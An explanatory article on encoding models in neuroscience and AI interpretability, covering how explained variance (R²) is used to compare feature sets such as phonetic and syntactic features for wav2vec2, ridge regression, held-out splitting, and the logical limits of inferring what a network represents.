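# Comparing feature sets with encoding models: using explained variance to decide what a network's activity tracks

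## Predicting a network's activity from candidate features

An encoding model is a function fitted to predict a network's internal activity from features that a researcher has chosen to describe the network's inputs. The network may be a brain region or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists developed the method to find out what information a brain region carries, and researchers who study artificial networks have adopted it more recently. Researchers mainly use encoding models to compare rival ideas about what a network keeps track of. They express each idea as a set of features, fit one model per set, and check which model better predicts the activity on inputs left out of the fitting. Many researchers interpret a model's better score as a sign that its features are closer to what the network represents.

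### Activations and feature sets

An artificial neural network consists of successive layers of simple computing elements called units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function, and passes on the result, called its activation.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) studies several networks, including wav2vec2, a speech model trained on 960 hours of recorded audiobooks. Wav2vec2 processes a recording as a series of frames, slices of audio about 25 milliseconds long. For each frame, each of its 12 layers produces 768 numbers, one per unit. To build a table X of one layer's activity, a researcher runs many recordings through the network and records that layer's numbers, with one row per frame and one column per unit. Shen and colleagues took at most 15 frames from each utterance and discarded the silent ones, leaving about 230,000 rows.

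A second table, Y, describes the same frames without reference to the network. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) includes in its definition the requirement that the features come from somewhere other than the system under study. For the speech model, one candidate set, Y_A, describes speech sounds. Shen and colleagues use software that estimates the probability that each frame belongs to each phone (an individual speech sound such as "s"). The other candidate set, Y_B, describes grammar: the part of speech of the word being spoken, its grammatical relation to other words, its depth in the sentence's syntax tree, its position in the sentence and a few similar properties. Because these properties belong to words rather than frames, the researchers align the text with the recording and give each frame the labels of the word it falls in.

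As a speaker says "cats", the phonetic features change from frame to frame while the grammatical features stay the same. An encoding model that uses only the grammatical features, Y_B, must therefore predict the same activations for every frame of the word.

### The two directions of prediction

A researcher can fit a function between the two tables in either direction. An encoding model runs from Y to X, predicting the 768 activations from the description of a frame. A decoding probe runs from X to Y, predicting the phone or the part of speech from the activations. Shen and colleagues write the two as g: Y → X and f: X → Y, and call the first an "encoding probe". Machine-learning researchers also use "encoder" and "decoder" for parts of a network, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn readers about this difference in meaning.

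An encoding model is not the inverse of a decoding probe. Thousands of different rows of activations may all belong to frames of nouns. A decoding probe can correctly map every one of them to the label "noun", but no function can recover the thousands of different rows from that one label. As Ivanova and colleagues describe the difference, a researcher uses a decoding probe to ask whether the activations suffice to predict the features, whatever else may make the activations vary, and an encoding model to ask how much of the variation in the activations the features account for. The second question is better suited to comparing feature sets because every candidate has to predict the same activations.

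### Linear regression and explained variance

The usual encoding model is a linear regression, a function that predicts each activation as a weighted sum of the features:

predicted activation = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₚyₚ

Here y₁ to yₚ are the p entries in one row of Y, w₁ to wₚ are the weights, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing the weights and constant that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual activations. Each unit gets its own weights, so a model of one wav2vec2 layer contains 768 such equations. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, which makes this ridge regression.

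A feature's weight is the amount by which the predicted activity changes when the feature rises by one, as Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) explain in their tutorial, *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*. A feature that is either present or absent is coded as a column of ones and zeros. If these columns sort the frames into exclusive groups, an unpenalized regression predicts the average activation of each group.

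In a simplified example with invented numbers, a researcher uses two models to predict one unit's activation, one from phones and the other from grammar. The example has only two phones, "s" and "a". In the frames used for fitting, the unit's activation averages 8 for "s" and 2 for "a". Across the same frames, it averages 5.5 in nouns and 4.5 in verbs. The researcher then applies both models to four frames not used for fitting.

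| Held-out frame | Actual activation | Predicted from the phone | Predicted from the part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| "s" in a noun | 9 | 8 | 5.5 |
| "a" in a noun | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| "s" in a verb | 7 | 8 | 4.5 |
| "a" in a verb | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

The standard score is explained variance, written R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

The four activations have a mean of 5, and their squared deviations from it add up to 38. The phonetic model's squared errors add up to 2, which gives an R² of about 0.95. The grammatical model's squared errors add up to 37, for an R² of about 0.03. On these frames, the phone explains nearly all the variance in the unit's activation, while the part of speech explains almost none.

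*Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) explains how to read R². A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the mean every time. The score can also fall below zero, often because the model has overfitted, matching chance patterns in the fitting data that do not recur in new data. Researchers compute R² on held-out data because of this risk, which grows with the complexity of the model. Shen and colleagues fit on 80 percent of their frames and test on the remaining 20 percent. They report the unexplained variance, 1 − R².

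Dupré la Tour and colleagues, writing for neuroscientists, use X for the features and y for the activity, the reverse of the notation here. They also call a feature set a "feature space".

### A feature set as a hypothesis

Identifying the phone "s" in a sound wave takes a hard, nonlinear computation, and identifying a direct object is harder still. In an encoding model, the researcher does this work beforehand, by hand or with other software, and the resulting table Y is the same for every unit in the layer. The regression only estimates the weights.

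*Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes an encoding model as two steps. The first step maps the stimulus to features. It can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and it expresses a hypothesis about what the brain region represents. The second step maps the features to the measured activity. It is linear, and it is the only step the researcher estimates from the activity. The researcher tests the hypothesis by estimating the weights and measuring how well the model predicts responses in held-out data.

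In the speech example, the phonetic hypothesis is that the layer's activations are closely approximated by weighted sums of phone probabilities. The hypothesis doesn't specify the weights, which are fitted to the activations of the 768 units. A single unit might respond to "s", or hundreds might each respond a little, and the regression would fit either case with different weights. But if the activations follow the speaker's voice, and the voice varies independently of the phones, no choice of weights will make phone probabilities predict the activations.

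Holdgraf and colleagues give an example from hearing of how the choice of features affects prediction. Features based on the raw sound pressure wave can predict the responses of fibres in the auditory nerve, but they do significantly worse for recordings from the auditory cortex, where the response is no longer linearly related to the wave. The features still contain all the information in the sound, but in the wrong form for that stage of processing.

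This is also why the second step is linear. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that a picture's meaning can be recovered from its pixels, so a flexible enough nonlinear regression could use pixels to predict activity in a brain area that responds to meaning. The regression itself would be extracting the meaning, so a good score would be poor evidence that the area represents pixels. For a linear model to predict well, the features must already contain the information in a form close to the one it takes in the activity.

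### From brain imaging to artificial networks

Physiologists had long fitted models of this kind to recordings from animals before brain-imaging researchers adopted them. The imaging researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records a signal related to blood oxygen in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. When Naselaris and colleagues wrote their review, the most popular way to study what such signals represent was to decode them. In a 2003 study, for instance, Cox and Savoy trained classifiers to tell from patterns of voxel activity whether a person was looking at a bird, a chair, a teapot or some other kind of object.

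The review's main example of an encoding model is a 2008 experiment by Kay and colleagues. They showed people many grey-scale photographs of natural scenes and recorded voxels in the early visual areas. They described the photographs using Gabor wavelets, small striped patterns that differ in location, orientation and fineness, because cells at early stages of vision were known to respond to such patterns. They fitted the weights by linear regression, and the models predicted responses to new photographs with an accuracy that Naselaris and colleagues call unprecedented. In the same year, Mitchell and colleagues predicted brain activity from meaning. They used labelled pictures of everyday objects as stimuli, and their features were how often each object's name occurs together with each of 25 common verbs.

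In 2009, Naselaris and colleagues compared rival feature sets by reanalyzing the data from the 2008 photograph study. They fitted two models to every voxel, one based on Gabor wavelets and one on a label for the scene's category. The wavelet model predicted well in early visual areas and the category model at higher stages of processing. They could test both models on the existing data because natural photographs have both kinds of property. An experiment with two fixed conditions, such as faces and houses, would have let them study little beyond the difference between those conditions. Recorded speech has the same advantage as natural photographs, since every sentence contains sounds, words and grammar.

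Researchers on artificial networks took up probing around 2016, and they too mostly used decoding. In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues described what these researchers could borrow from neuroscience. They argued that the direction of a probe should depend on the researcher's goal, and they recommended an encoding model for deciding which of several feature sets corresponds best to a network's internal representations. In their example, if phonetic features predict the activations more accurately than syntactic features do, the system is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one. They cited studies of people understanding language that had compared syntactic, semantic and discourse-level features, or rival models of sentence parsing, by how well each predicted brain activity.

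Three years after the proposal, He and colleagues, including Ivanova, still found encoding models "comparatively absent" from research on interpreting artificial networks. In 2026, Shen and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for both speech and text.

### What changes when the network is artificial

A brain scanner gives a blurred, noisy record of a small part of the brain's activity. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) stresses that a researcher can observe every unit of an artificial network at once, under any experimental condition, and can read off every connection. This requires access to the network itself. He et al. note that a company may offer a model only through an interface that hides its internals, in which case there is no table X to predict.

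The absence of measurement noise matters most for the score. When a person sees the same photograph twice, the voxels respond somewhat differently each time. No function of the photograph can predict that difference, so even a perfect encoding model of a brain region has an R² below 1. Neuroscientists therefore have to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score the noise allows. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists such noise among the problems that do not arise for artificial networks. A trained network that runs without deliberately added randomness gives the same activations for the same recording every time. If the phonetic model of a layer reaches an R² of 0.4, the missing 0.6 reflects properties of the input that the features leave out, relations that a linear function cannot capture, or weights estimated from too few frames.

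Lindsay sees full access to an artificial network as a source of discipline, because researchers can't explain a model's failures by unrecorded input from another region or a change in the animal's state, as a neuroscientist can. But they still have to come up with the hypotheses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that researchers know a neural network's formal properties completely and still lack scientific understanding of it. In terms of the two tables, X is exact, but the choice of Y is as open as it is for a brain.

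Researchers can also alter an artificial network more precisely than any experiment can alter a brain. They can set a unit's activation to zero, or replace it with the activation from another input, and see how the output changes. Encoding models don't involve such interventions. When Shen and colleagues remove a feature set, they delete columns from Y and refit the regression, leaving the network and its activations unchanged. They therefore describe their method as observational. It measures how activations and features vary together, but doesn't show what part those activations play in the network's computation.

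## Why higher explained variance is read as closer correspondence

Ivanova and colleagues give the usual argument for treating a better score as evidence about the network. Two feature sets may be equally decodable from the activations, but if one explains more of the variance, it is "likely closer to the 'true' underlying representation". Written out, the argument runs:

1. Decoding probes may recover Y_A and Y_B equally well from the activations X, so decoding accuracy does not settle which set corresponds better to X.
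2. An encoding model based on Y_A explains more of the variance in X than one based on Y_B.
3. The closer a feature set is to what the network represents, the more variance it tends to explain.
4. So Y_A is probably closer than Y_B to what the network represents.

Ivanova and colleagues don't state premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it. The premise holds only when the feature sets are otherwise comparable. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a much more complex set will probably fit better regardless of what the network represents.

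Some neuroscientists make a stronger claim, without the "likely". Dupré la Tour and colleagues write that identifying the information in a brain area "amounts to" finding the features that predict its activity. Naselaris and Kay (2015), in *Resolving ambiguities of MVPA using explicit models of representation*, hold that researchers can use explicit models to identify the specific representations encoded in brain activity.

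### Why decoding accuracy cannot rank feature sets

Shen and colleagues trained decoding probes on wav2vec2 activations to identify the speaker and the phone. At the best layer for each task, the probes reached 94.5 percent balanced accuracy for speakers and 70.3 percent for phones. Balanced accuracy averages over the classes, so common ones don't dominate. These scores don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more than the phone does, because the two tasks have different numbers of labels. Shen and colleagues argue that even after a correction for this, the two scores have no common scale.

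The problem gets worse when one feature is a label and the other a continuous quantity. Naselaris and colleagues point out that a researcher would score the label by the percentage of correct answers and the quantity by something like a correlation. Encoding models avoid this problem because they all predict the same activations.

Naselaris and colleagues also note that a researcher might decode any number of feature sets from the same activity. Decoding one set perfectly therefore does not rule out any other. Explained variance, by contrast, has a fixed total. If two feature sets are uncorrelated, their R² scores cannot sum to more than 1, so if one set explains 0.9 of the variance, the other can explain at most 0.1.

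In philosophy, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that decoding information from neural activity gives strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensitivity from specificity. A response is sensitive to a feature if an observer can infer the feature from the response. It is specific to a feature if the feature explains a large proportion of the response's variability. A decoding probe tests for sensitivity, and an encoding model tests for specificity. A response often has one property without the other. For instance, it can be sensitive to a feature but not specific to it when something else also makes the response vary.

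### A two-unit example

Suppose a layer has two units. Two properties of the input, a and b, vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first unit's activation is 3a and the second's is b. A decoding probe can recover both properties perfectly by dividing the first activation by 3 to get a and copying the second to get b.

The first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, for a total of 10. An encoding model that uses only *a* predicts the first unit exactly. It can do no better for the second unit than predict its mean, so its squared error there averages 1. A model that uses only *b* predicts the second unit exactly but misses all the variation in the first, for an average squared error of 9.

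R² from a = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9

R² from b = 1 − 9/10 = 0.1

Ivanova and colleagues would conclude that feature set a is closer than feature set b to what this layer represents. This is clearly true in one sense, because the activations predicted from a are closer to the real ones.

But the whole difference comes from the factor of 3. The score adds up squared errors across units, so a unit with a wider range counts for more. A researcher who computed R² for each unit separately and averaged the two would get 0.5 for both properties. Information-based measures also produce a tie. If a and b are coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, the layer has four equally likely activation patterns, which carry two bits of information, and each property accounts for one bit. Pohl and colleagues measure variability in this way, and by their measure the layer is equally specific to a and b.

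Premise 3 therefore includes the assumption that a property has a larger place in the representation if it makes a larger difference to the activations. We can't tell from any encoding model of this layer whether the later layers also give larger differences more weight.

### Five conclusions a researcher might draw

When researchers say that activations "encode" or "represent" some features, they may be making any of several claims, and a higher R² is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

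| Conclusion | What it claims | What it needs besides a higher R² |
|---|---|---|
| The activity covaries with the features | Activations differ systematically when the features differ | Nothing, for inputs like those tested |
| The activity contains the features | An observer could recover the features from the activations | A decoding test |
| The features organise the activity | Most of the difference between two inputs' activations goes with a difference in these features | An R² that is high in itself, and a reason to prefer these features to equivalent ones |
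| The features drive the activity | Changing these features of the input, and nothing else, would change the activations | Control over everything correlated with the features |
| The network uses the features | Later processing depends on this information | An intervention on the activations |

R² measures covariation, so a higher R² means closer correspondence in that sense. Containment follows only in part. Naselaris and colleagues note that if an encoding model predicts better than chance, it must be possible to decode some information about the features. But a higher R² doesn't mean that the activations contain the features more completely. In the two-unit example, a property d that has a correlation of 0.8 with a and is independent of b would explain 0.64 of the first unit's variance and none of the second's. Its overall R² would be about 0.58, nearly six times that of b, yet a linear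 probe could recover d only approximately, while it could recover b exactly.

The comparison comes closer to establishing how the layer's activity is organised. For any two inputs, the squared distance between their activations is 9 times the squared difference in a, plus the squared difference in b. On average, a contributes 90 percent of that squared distance, so it largely determines which inputs have similar activations. This conclusion depends on the score being as high as 0.9, and wouldn't follow from a score of 0.2 against a rival's 0.1. Even 0.9 doesn't single out a as the right description, since other features can yield the same predictions.

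Explained variance does not depend on what happens after the layer, so it cannot establish that the network uses the information. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) reserve the word "representation" for activity that serves to convey information to other regions, which use it to produce behaviour. They write that explained variance demonstrates that the information is present, and that calling it a representation adds a claim about its function. They think neuroscientists sometimes make this jump too easily because it is so natural in the study of the senses.

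### The step to "primarily driven by"

Ivanova and colleagues make a causal claim themselves. In their example of phonetic and syntactic features, they first say only that the better-scoring set is "likely closer". In the next sentence they say that activation is "primarily driven by" the phonetic features, and they use this claim to get from the better score to a "phonetic processor".

A feature set's higher score doesn't justify saying that the network's activity "primarily" tracks it. Suppose the phonetic model explains 0.12 of the variance and the syntactic model 0.08. Then 0.88 of the variance has a source other than the phonetic features. Even if the phonetic model explained 0.4, an untested set uncorrelated with the phonetic features could explain 0.6. If the phonetic model explained more than 0.5, no uncorrelated set could do better, though a correlated one could.

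"Driven" is harder to assess. The input causes the activations of an artificial network, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas count it as an advantage of sensory encoding models that they run in the same direction as the processing, from stimulus to response. But it remains uncertain which property of the input causes the activations. In the two-unit example, a researcher who tests d and b but overlooks a will find that d explains far more variance than b. It would be false to conclude that d drives the activity, because changing d while holding a fixed would not change either unit.

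Pohl and colleagues illustrate the same error with apples. A researcher is looking for brain activity that represents ripeness and uses a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe. Activity that responds to colour will then seem to represent ripeness. The remedy is to use a variety that can be green even when ripe. Once the researcher holds colour fixed, the activity no longer carries information about ripeness.

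The same problem arises with speech. Phones differ in acoustic properties, such as the resonances of the vocal tract. If a layer tracked only those resonances, phonetic features would explain more of the variance in its activity than syntactic ones, even if the layer never grouped sounds into phones. Comparing phonetic with syntactic features cannot reveal this, so researchers also need to test acoustic features, as Shen and colleagues did.

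A more charitable reading is possible, because neuroscientists often say that a stimulus drives a neuron when they mean only that the neuron responds to it. In the next part of their paper, Ivanova and colleagues call probing a correlational method, and they suggest using encoding models to find units "strongly driven by certain features" and then altering those units to test for causal effects. On this reading, the phonetic result means that the activations vary more with phones than with syntax, which a higher R² does support. But the result still wouldn't show that the layer does phonetic processing, because the layer might only be passing on the output of an earlier one that does.

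### The best of the candidates tried

A comparison ranks only the feature sets it includes. Suppose a researcher studying the two-unit layer compares b with a property unrelated to either unit. The researcher would rank b higher because it explains 10 percent of the layer's variance and the other property explains none, but the remaining 90 percent would be unexplained. Similarly, when Naselaris and colleagues compared wavelet and scene-category models, neither model predicted some voxels well. One model must still score higher for such a voxel, but its features poorly describe what the voxel responds to.

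The absolute score is a partial safeguard. Naselaris and colleagues describe an ideal end to the search, in which a model explains all the variance that isn't noise. They would then see no need to test more feature sets and would regard that model's features as a complete list of what the region represents. (Equivalent feature sets are a problem for this last claim.) For a network without noise, the search would end at an R² of 1, so any lower score is a reason to test more feature sets.

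Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain why researchers need to compare rival models. They describe a "single-model-significance fallacy", in which a researcher treats a model as supported just because it explains significant variance. They note that a significant linear correlation shows that two variables depend on each other, but not that the dependence is linear. Similarly, an encoding model that predicts responses to new images better than chance shows that a brain region carries information about the images, but not that the model captures how the region computes its response. Even a bad model can pass this test, especially if it has many fitted parameters.

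In the speech example, an R² reliably above zero for the phonetic model rules out very little. Phones are correlated with acoustics, with words and to some degree with grammar, so the phonetic model would explain some variance in a layer that tracked any of these. Those correlations are a much less plausible explanation if the phonetic model outperforms models based on all the others.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore ask researchers to test several models, report the share of the explainable variance each one accounts for, and check statistically whether the differences between them are real. They add that the choice of test data limits the claim. A model might predict new measurements of the same stimuli, new stimuli of the same kind, or stimuli of a different kind. The first test is trivial for a network without noise. Shen and colleagues tested on held-out frames, but these came from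 the same speakers and audiobook collection as the frames used for fitting, so their rankings apply to read speech of that sort. A stricter test would fit the models on audiobooks and evaluate them on telephone calls, for example.

### Affirming the consequent

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) criticise neuroscientists who find that an artificial network's activity correlates with brain data and infer that the brain works as the network does. This reasoning can be reconstructed as "if the model does what people do, it will correlate with human data; it does correlate; therefore it does what people do." The argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers Q from "if Q, then P" and P.

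Guest and Martin illustrate the danger with a mechanical clock and a digital clock that look the same from the outside. Someone who inferred from the matching displays that the insides also match would conclude that the digital clock needs winding. Guest and Martin also cite a cautionary paper by Meijer, who found that the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency.

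The argument for comparing feature sets has the same form. According to premise 3, features close to what the network represents will tend to predict its activations well. The phonetic features predict well, so the researcher concludes that they are close. This is not deductively valid, because features that merely correlate with the right ones would predict well too.

The objection applies to claims about how a system works, but not to claims about covariation, which R² measures directly. If a researcher fitted an encoding model to the two clocks, using the hour and the minute as features, the model would predict both displays perfectly, and the researcher could correctly conclude that both displays track the time. The fit would not justify a conclusion about the gears or circuits that produce the displays. Calling a system a "phonetic processor" is a claim about how it works, so it is open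 to the objection.

A defender can reply that the comparison was never meant as a deduction. It is an inference to the best available explanation, also called abduction, in which a researcher accepts the hypothesis that accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. Probability theory makes the reply more precise. For two hypotheses, phonetic and syntactic,

P(phonetic | result) / P(syntactic | result) = P(phonetic) / P(syntactic) × P(result | phonetic) / P(result | syntactic)

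The vertical bar means "given". The phonetic features are much more likely to clearly outperform the syntactic ones if the layer tracks phones than if it tracks syntax, so the last fraction is large and the result shifts the odds towards phones. But the phonetic features are also likely to outperform the syntactic ones if the layer tracks acoustics, so the result does little to separate the phonetic hypothesis from the acoustic one.

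Guest and Martin anticipate this reply. They observe that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and that it works only when researchers have a selection of good explanations to choose from. They suspect that researchers in their own field may not have reached that point. This condition seems right, but it doesn't refute the method. It means that how much we can learn from a comparison depends on how good the candidate explanations are.

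A low score supports a firmer inference than a high one. If the activations were close to weighted sums of the syntactic features, a syntactic model fitted to enough data would predict them well, so if it predicts them badly, they are not close to such sums. This argument is valid, although the layer may still hold syntactic information in some nonlinear form. Guest and Martin complain that researchers who compare networks with brains rarely reason this way. For example, when an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda makes an image-recognition network label it a gibbon, researchers tend to propose changes to the network or its training rather than conclude that it is unlike human vision.

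Whether a candidate feature set is a good one depends partly on outside knowledge. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton, who holds that facts about a subject justify the inductions made in it. A chemist can measure the melting point of one sample of an element and generalise to all of it, because an element is uniform. The same inference fails for wax, which varies in composition. Physiology gave the wavelet models of early vision this kind of support. The phonetic and syntactic features in the speech example come from the study of human language, but Wav2vec2 learned from unlabelled audio and may divide up sounds in ways that linguists have no category for.

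## Fitting the models and measuring explained variance

After choosing the candidate feature sets, a researcher still has to decide which inputs to sample, which to hold out, how strongly to penalise large weights, and how to combine the scores of hundreds of units. The way the data are split and the way the units' scores are combined can reverse the ranking of the feature sets.

### Sampling inputs and aligning the features

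The researcher runs whole recordings or texts through the network before picking the rows of X, because a transformer's activations for one frame or word also depend on the surrounding ones. Using every frame of speech would add many rows but little information, since neighbouring frames tend to be similar, and it would give long utterances more weight than short ones. Shen and colleagues took at most 15 frames per utterance, which limits both effects. For BERT, a transformer trained on written text, they took at most 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) per utterance, which gave about 180,000 rows.

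Each row of X then needs a matching row of Y. Shen and colleagues gave each frame the labels of its word through forced alignment, in which software uses a recording and its transcript to estimate when each word begins and ends. In BERT, every piece of a word gets the labels of the whole word.

Alignment errors can bias the comparison. Shen and colleagues computed the acoustic and phonetic features directly from the sound, but the grammatical and lexical features depend on estimated word boundaries. A frame near a misplaced boundary gets the wrong word's labels, which lowers the score of the word-based features only.

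### Holding out data

Next, the researcher sets aside some of the rows for testing, and how far the result generalizes depends on which rows are chosen. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider a second measurement of the same inputs enough when those inputs cover the whole domain, as in a study of how motor cortex represents the five fingers. It is not enough for photographs, because a photograph of a cat and one of a dog produce different activity even in the retina. Telling those two photographs apart on a second viewing reveals almost nothing about how a region represents animals, so the researcher has to test on photographs of other cats and dogs.

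With language, "new inputs of the same kind" can mean several things. In the speech example, the possible tests run from lenient to strict:

| Held-out data | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Other frames of the same utterances | The model can fill in gaps in recordings it was fitted on |
| Other utterances by the same speakers | The result holds for new sentences from these speakers |
| All the recordings of some speakers | The result holds for new speakers reading similar books |
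| Spontaneous conversations | The result holds for speech of another kind |

*Open reviews* (Nastase, 2025), a collection of signed peer reviews, lists stricter tests that some brain studies have used: on entirely new stories, on words that never occur in the fitting data, and on the brains of other participants.

Some of these tests can't be used with certain feature sets. Shen and colleagues describe speaker identity with one column per speaker. If they had held out whole speakers, the model would have had no data for estimating those speakers' weights, and speaker identity would have scored badly however strongly it shaped the activations. They therefore divided each speaker's frames between the fitting and test data in the same proportion. They don't report whether frames from one utterance could appear in both.

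### Ridge regression

For each unit, ridge regression chooses the weights w₁ to wₚ and the constant b that minimise

sum over rows of (actual activation − predicted activation)² + λ(w₁² + … + wₚ²)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary linear regression. If every column of Y and X has a mean of zero, the weights for all the units together are

W = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹YᵀX

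where Yᵀ is the transpose of Y and I is the identity matrix. With one feature, this reduces to w = Σyx / (Σy² + λ). Suppose Σyx is 200 and Σy² is 100. Ordinary regression gives a weight of 2, and a penalty of λ = 100 halves it to 1. With a hundred times more data of the same kind, the sums become 20,000 and 10,000, and the same penalty only reduces the weight to 1.98.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty. When features are correlated, many combinations of weights fit the data almost equally well, and a small change in the data can shift the weights a lot. When there are more features than rows, infinitely many combinations fit perfectly, and most of them predict new data badly. Adding λ makes the solution unique and stable.

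The penalty also makes the result depend on the features' units. A researcher who records pitch in kilohertz rather than hertz needs a weight 1,000 times larger for the same prediction, and ridge regression penalises the square of that weight. Researchers therefore usually rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nastase adds that they should compute the means and variances from the fitting data alone, since otherwise the rescaling carries information from the test data into the fit.

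Rescaling the features makes an assumption about the network. Using ridge regression is equivalent to assuming in advance that all the weights have the same typical size, so a feature with a larger variance should contribute more to the activity. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, conclude that the penalty is an essential part of the hypothesis. Two researchers who use the same features on different scales are therefore testing slightly different hypotheses.

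### Tuning the penalty

If λ is too small, the model overfits, and if it is too large, the model underfits. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation within the fitting data. They set aside part of those data, fit a model on the rest for each candidate λ, and measure how well each model predicts the part set aside. They repeat this for several divisions of the data and choose the λ with the best average score. They then refit the model on all the fitting data, and only then score it on the test data. Choosing λ by its test score would inflate that score.

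Shen and colleagues tried nine penalty values from 0.001 to 100,000 and repeated the search for every combination of feature sets. Repeating the search makes the comparison fairer, because the best penalty depends on how many features a set has, how correlated they are and how well they predict. When one model includes several sets, a researcher can also give each set its own penalty.

### How a random split leaks information

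Held-out data protect against overfitting only if they are independent of the fitting data. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when they are not. In this line of research, a language model's activations are the features, and brain activity takes the place of X.

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who had split the data at random and compared 43 models. The best was GPT2-XL, a transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token. In one dataset it accounted for all of the variance that wasn't noise, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word.

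In the main dataset, participants read short passages one sentence at a time, and the scanner recorded one fMRI image after each sentence. The first experiment had nine participants and 96 passages of four sentences, and the second had six participants and 72 passages of three or four sentences. Because the signal changes slowly, consecutive brain images resemble each other regardless of what the sentences mean. A random split may put three images from a passage in the fitting data and the fourth in the test data.

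To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a feature set that contains no information about language. They gave every image its own column, with a one in that image's row and zeros elsewhere, and blurred the ones across neighbouring images of the same passage. Images close together in time therefore have similar features, while images from different passages share no nonzero features. With a random split, the weights fitted to three images of a passage help predict the fourth. If the researcher instead keeps each passage whole, the columns for a test passage contain only zeros in the fitting data. Ridge regression gives those columns weights of zero, so the model predicts only the mean.

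With random splits, this timing model outperformed GPT2-XL in both passage experiments. In a second dataset, five participants read 52 isolated sentences while electrodes recorded activity from the surface of their brains. The timing model did about 92 percent as well as GPT2-XL on that dataset.

| | Passages, experiment 1 | Passages, experiment 2 | Isolated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the timing model also accounts for | 81.5% | 62.7% | 56.8% |
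| Variance that GPT2-XL adds, relative to what the timing model explains alone | 15.3% | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Correlation between random-split and whole-passage (or whole-sentence) scores across GPT2-XL's layers | −0.93 | −0.76 | 0.62 |

The negative correlations mean that the choice of split reversed the ranking of the layers. The early and late layers predicted the passage data best with random splits, but the intermediate layers did best with whole passages held out. In the third dataset, in which five participants listened to eight stories, the timing model's R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance.

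Some of the variance that the timing model explains may not be an artefact. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that sentences in one passage are related in meaning, so brain activity that follows meaning would also be more similar within a passage. But a random split lets a model predict any activity that persists while a participant reads a passage, even if it is unrelated to reading.

Splitting the data properly, by holding out whole passages, did not remove every problem. GPT2-XL reached an R² of 0.032 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second, while sentence length and position alone reached 0.013 and 0.031. When Feghhi and colleagues added word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning regardless of context), the simple features reached 0.025 and 0.040, slightly better than GPT2-XL in the second experiment.

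Feghhi and colleagues also explained why an untrained GPT2-XL predicts brain activity at all. Sentence length and position accounted for 98 percent of its explained variance in the first experiment and 100 percent in the second. Because there was only one brain image per sentence, they had summed the activations of all the tokens in each sentence. These sums grow with sentence length, so the features encoded it.

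The same group later tested a wider range of models on three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that random splits contributed to influential but spurious findings, and that the way researchers extract activations can favour one class of language model over another.

Nastase, who reviewed an earlier version, agrees about the splits but warns against generalising. His check of papers he knew suggested that most published studies do not use random splits, and Hadidi and colleagues also write that many studies avoid these pitfalls. Nastase considers the three datasets small and unusual. In the reanalysis, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain activity better. He notes that Caucheteux and King found this relationship with 100 participants in fMRI and 95 in magnetoencephalography,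 which records the brain's magnetic fields. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence against using random splits, but weaker evidence against every conclusion researchers drew from them.

Frames from one utterance share a speaker, a microphone and a sentence, so they are correlated even without the slow drift of a scanner signal. A feature set with one column per utterance would score well on a random split of frames but explain no variance in held-out utterances. This is much less of a concern for Shen and colleagues' features, because their 230,000 frames come from at least 15,000 utterances. That is far more than the number of feature columns, so a linear model cannot memorise the utterances one by one. Keeping each utterance on one side of the split would take little effort and would ensure that memorising utterances could not raise the score.

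### R² and correlation

Some researchers score their models by the correlation between predicted and actual activations instead of R². Correlation ignores errors of scale. For example, a unit might have held-out activations of 9, 2, 7 and 2, with a mean of 5, and the penalty might shrink the predictions halfway towards that mean, to 7, 3.5, 6 and 3.5. The correlation is then 1, but the squared errors add up to 9.5 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 38, so R² is 0.75. Correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the activations rise and fall as predicted, while R² also measures whether the predicted sizes are right.

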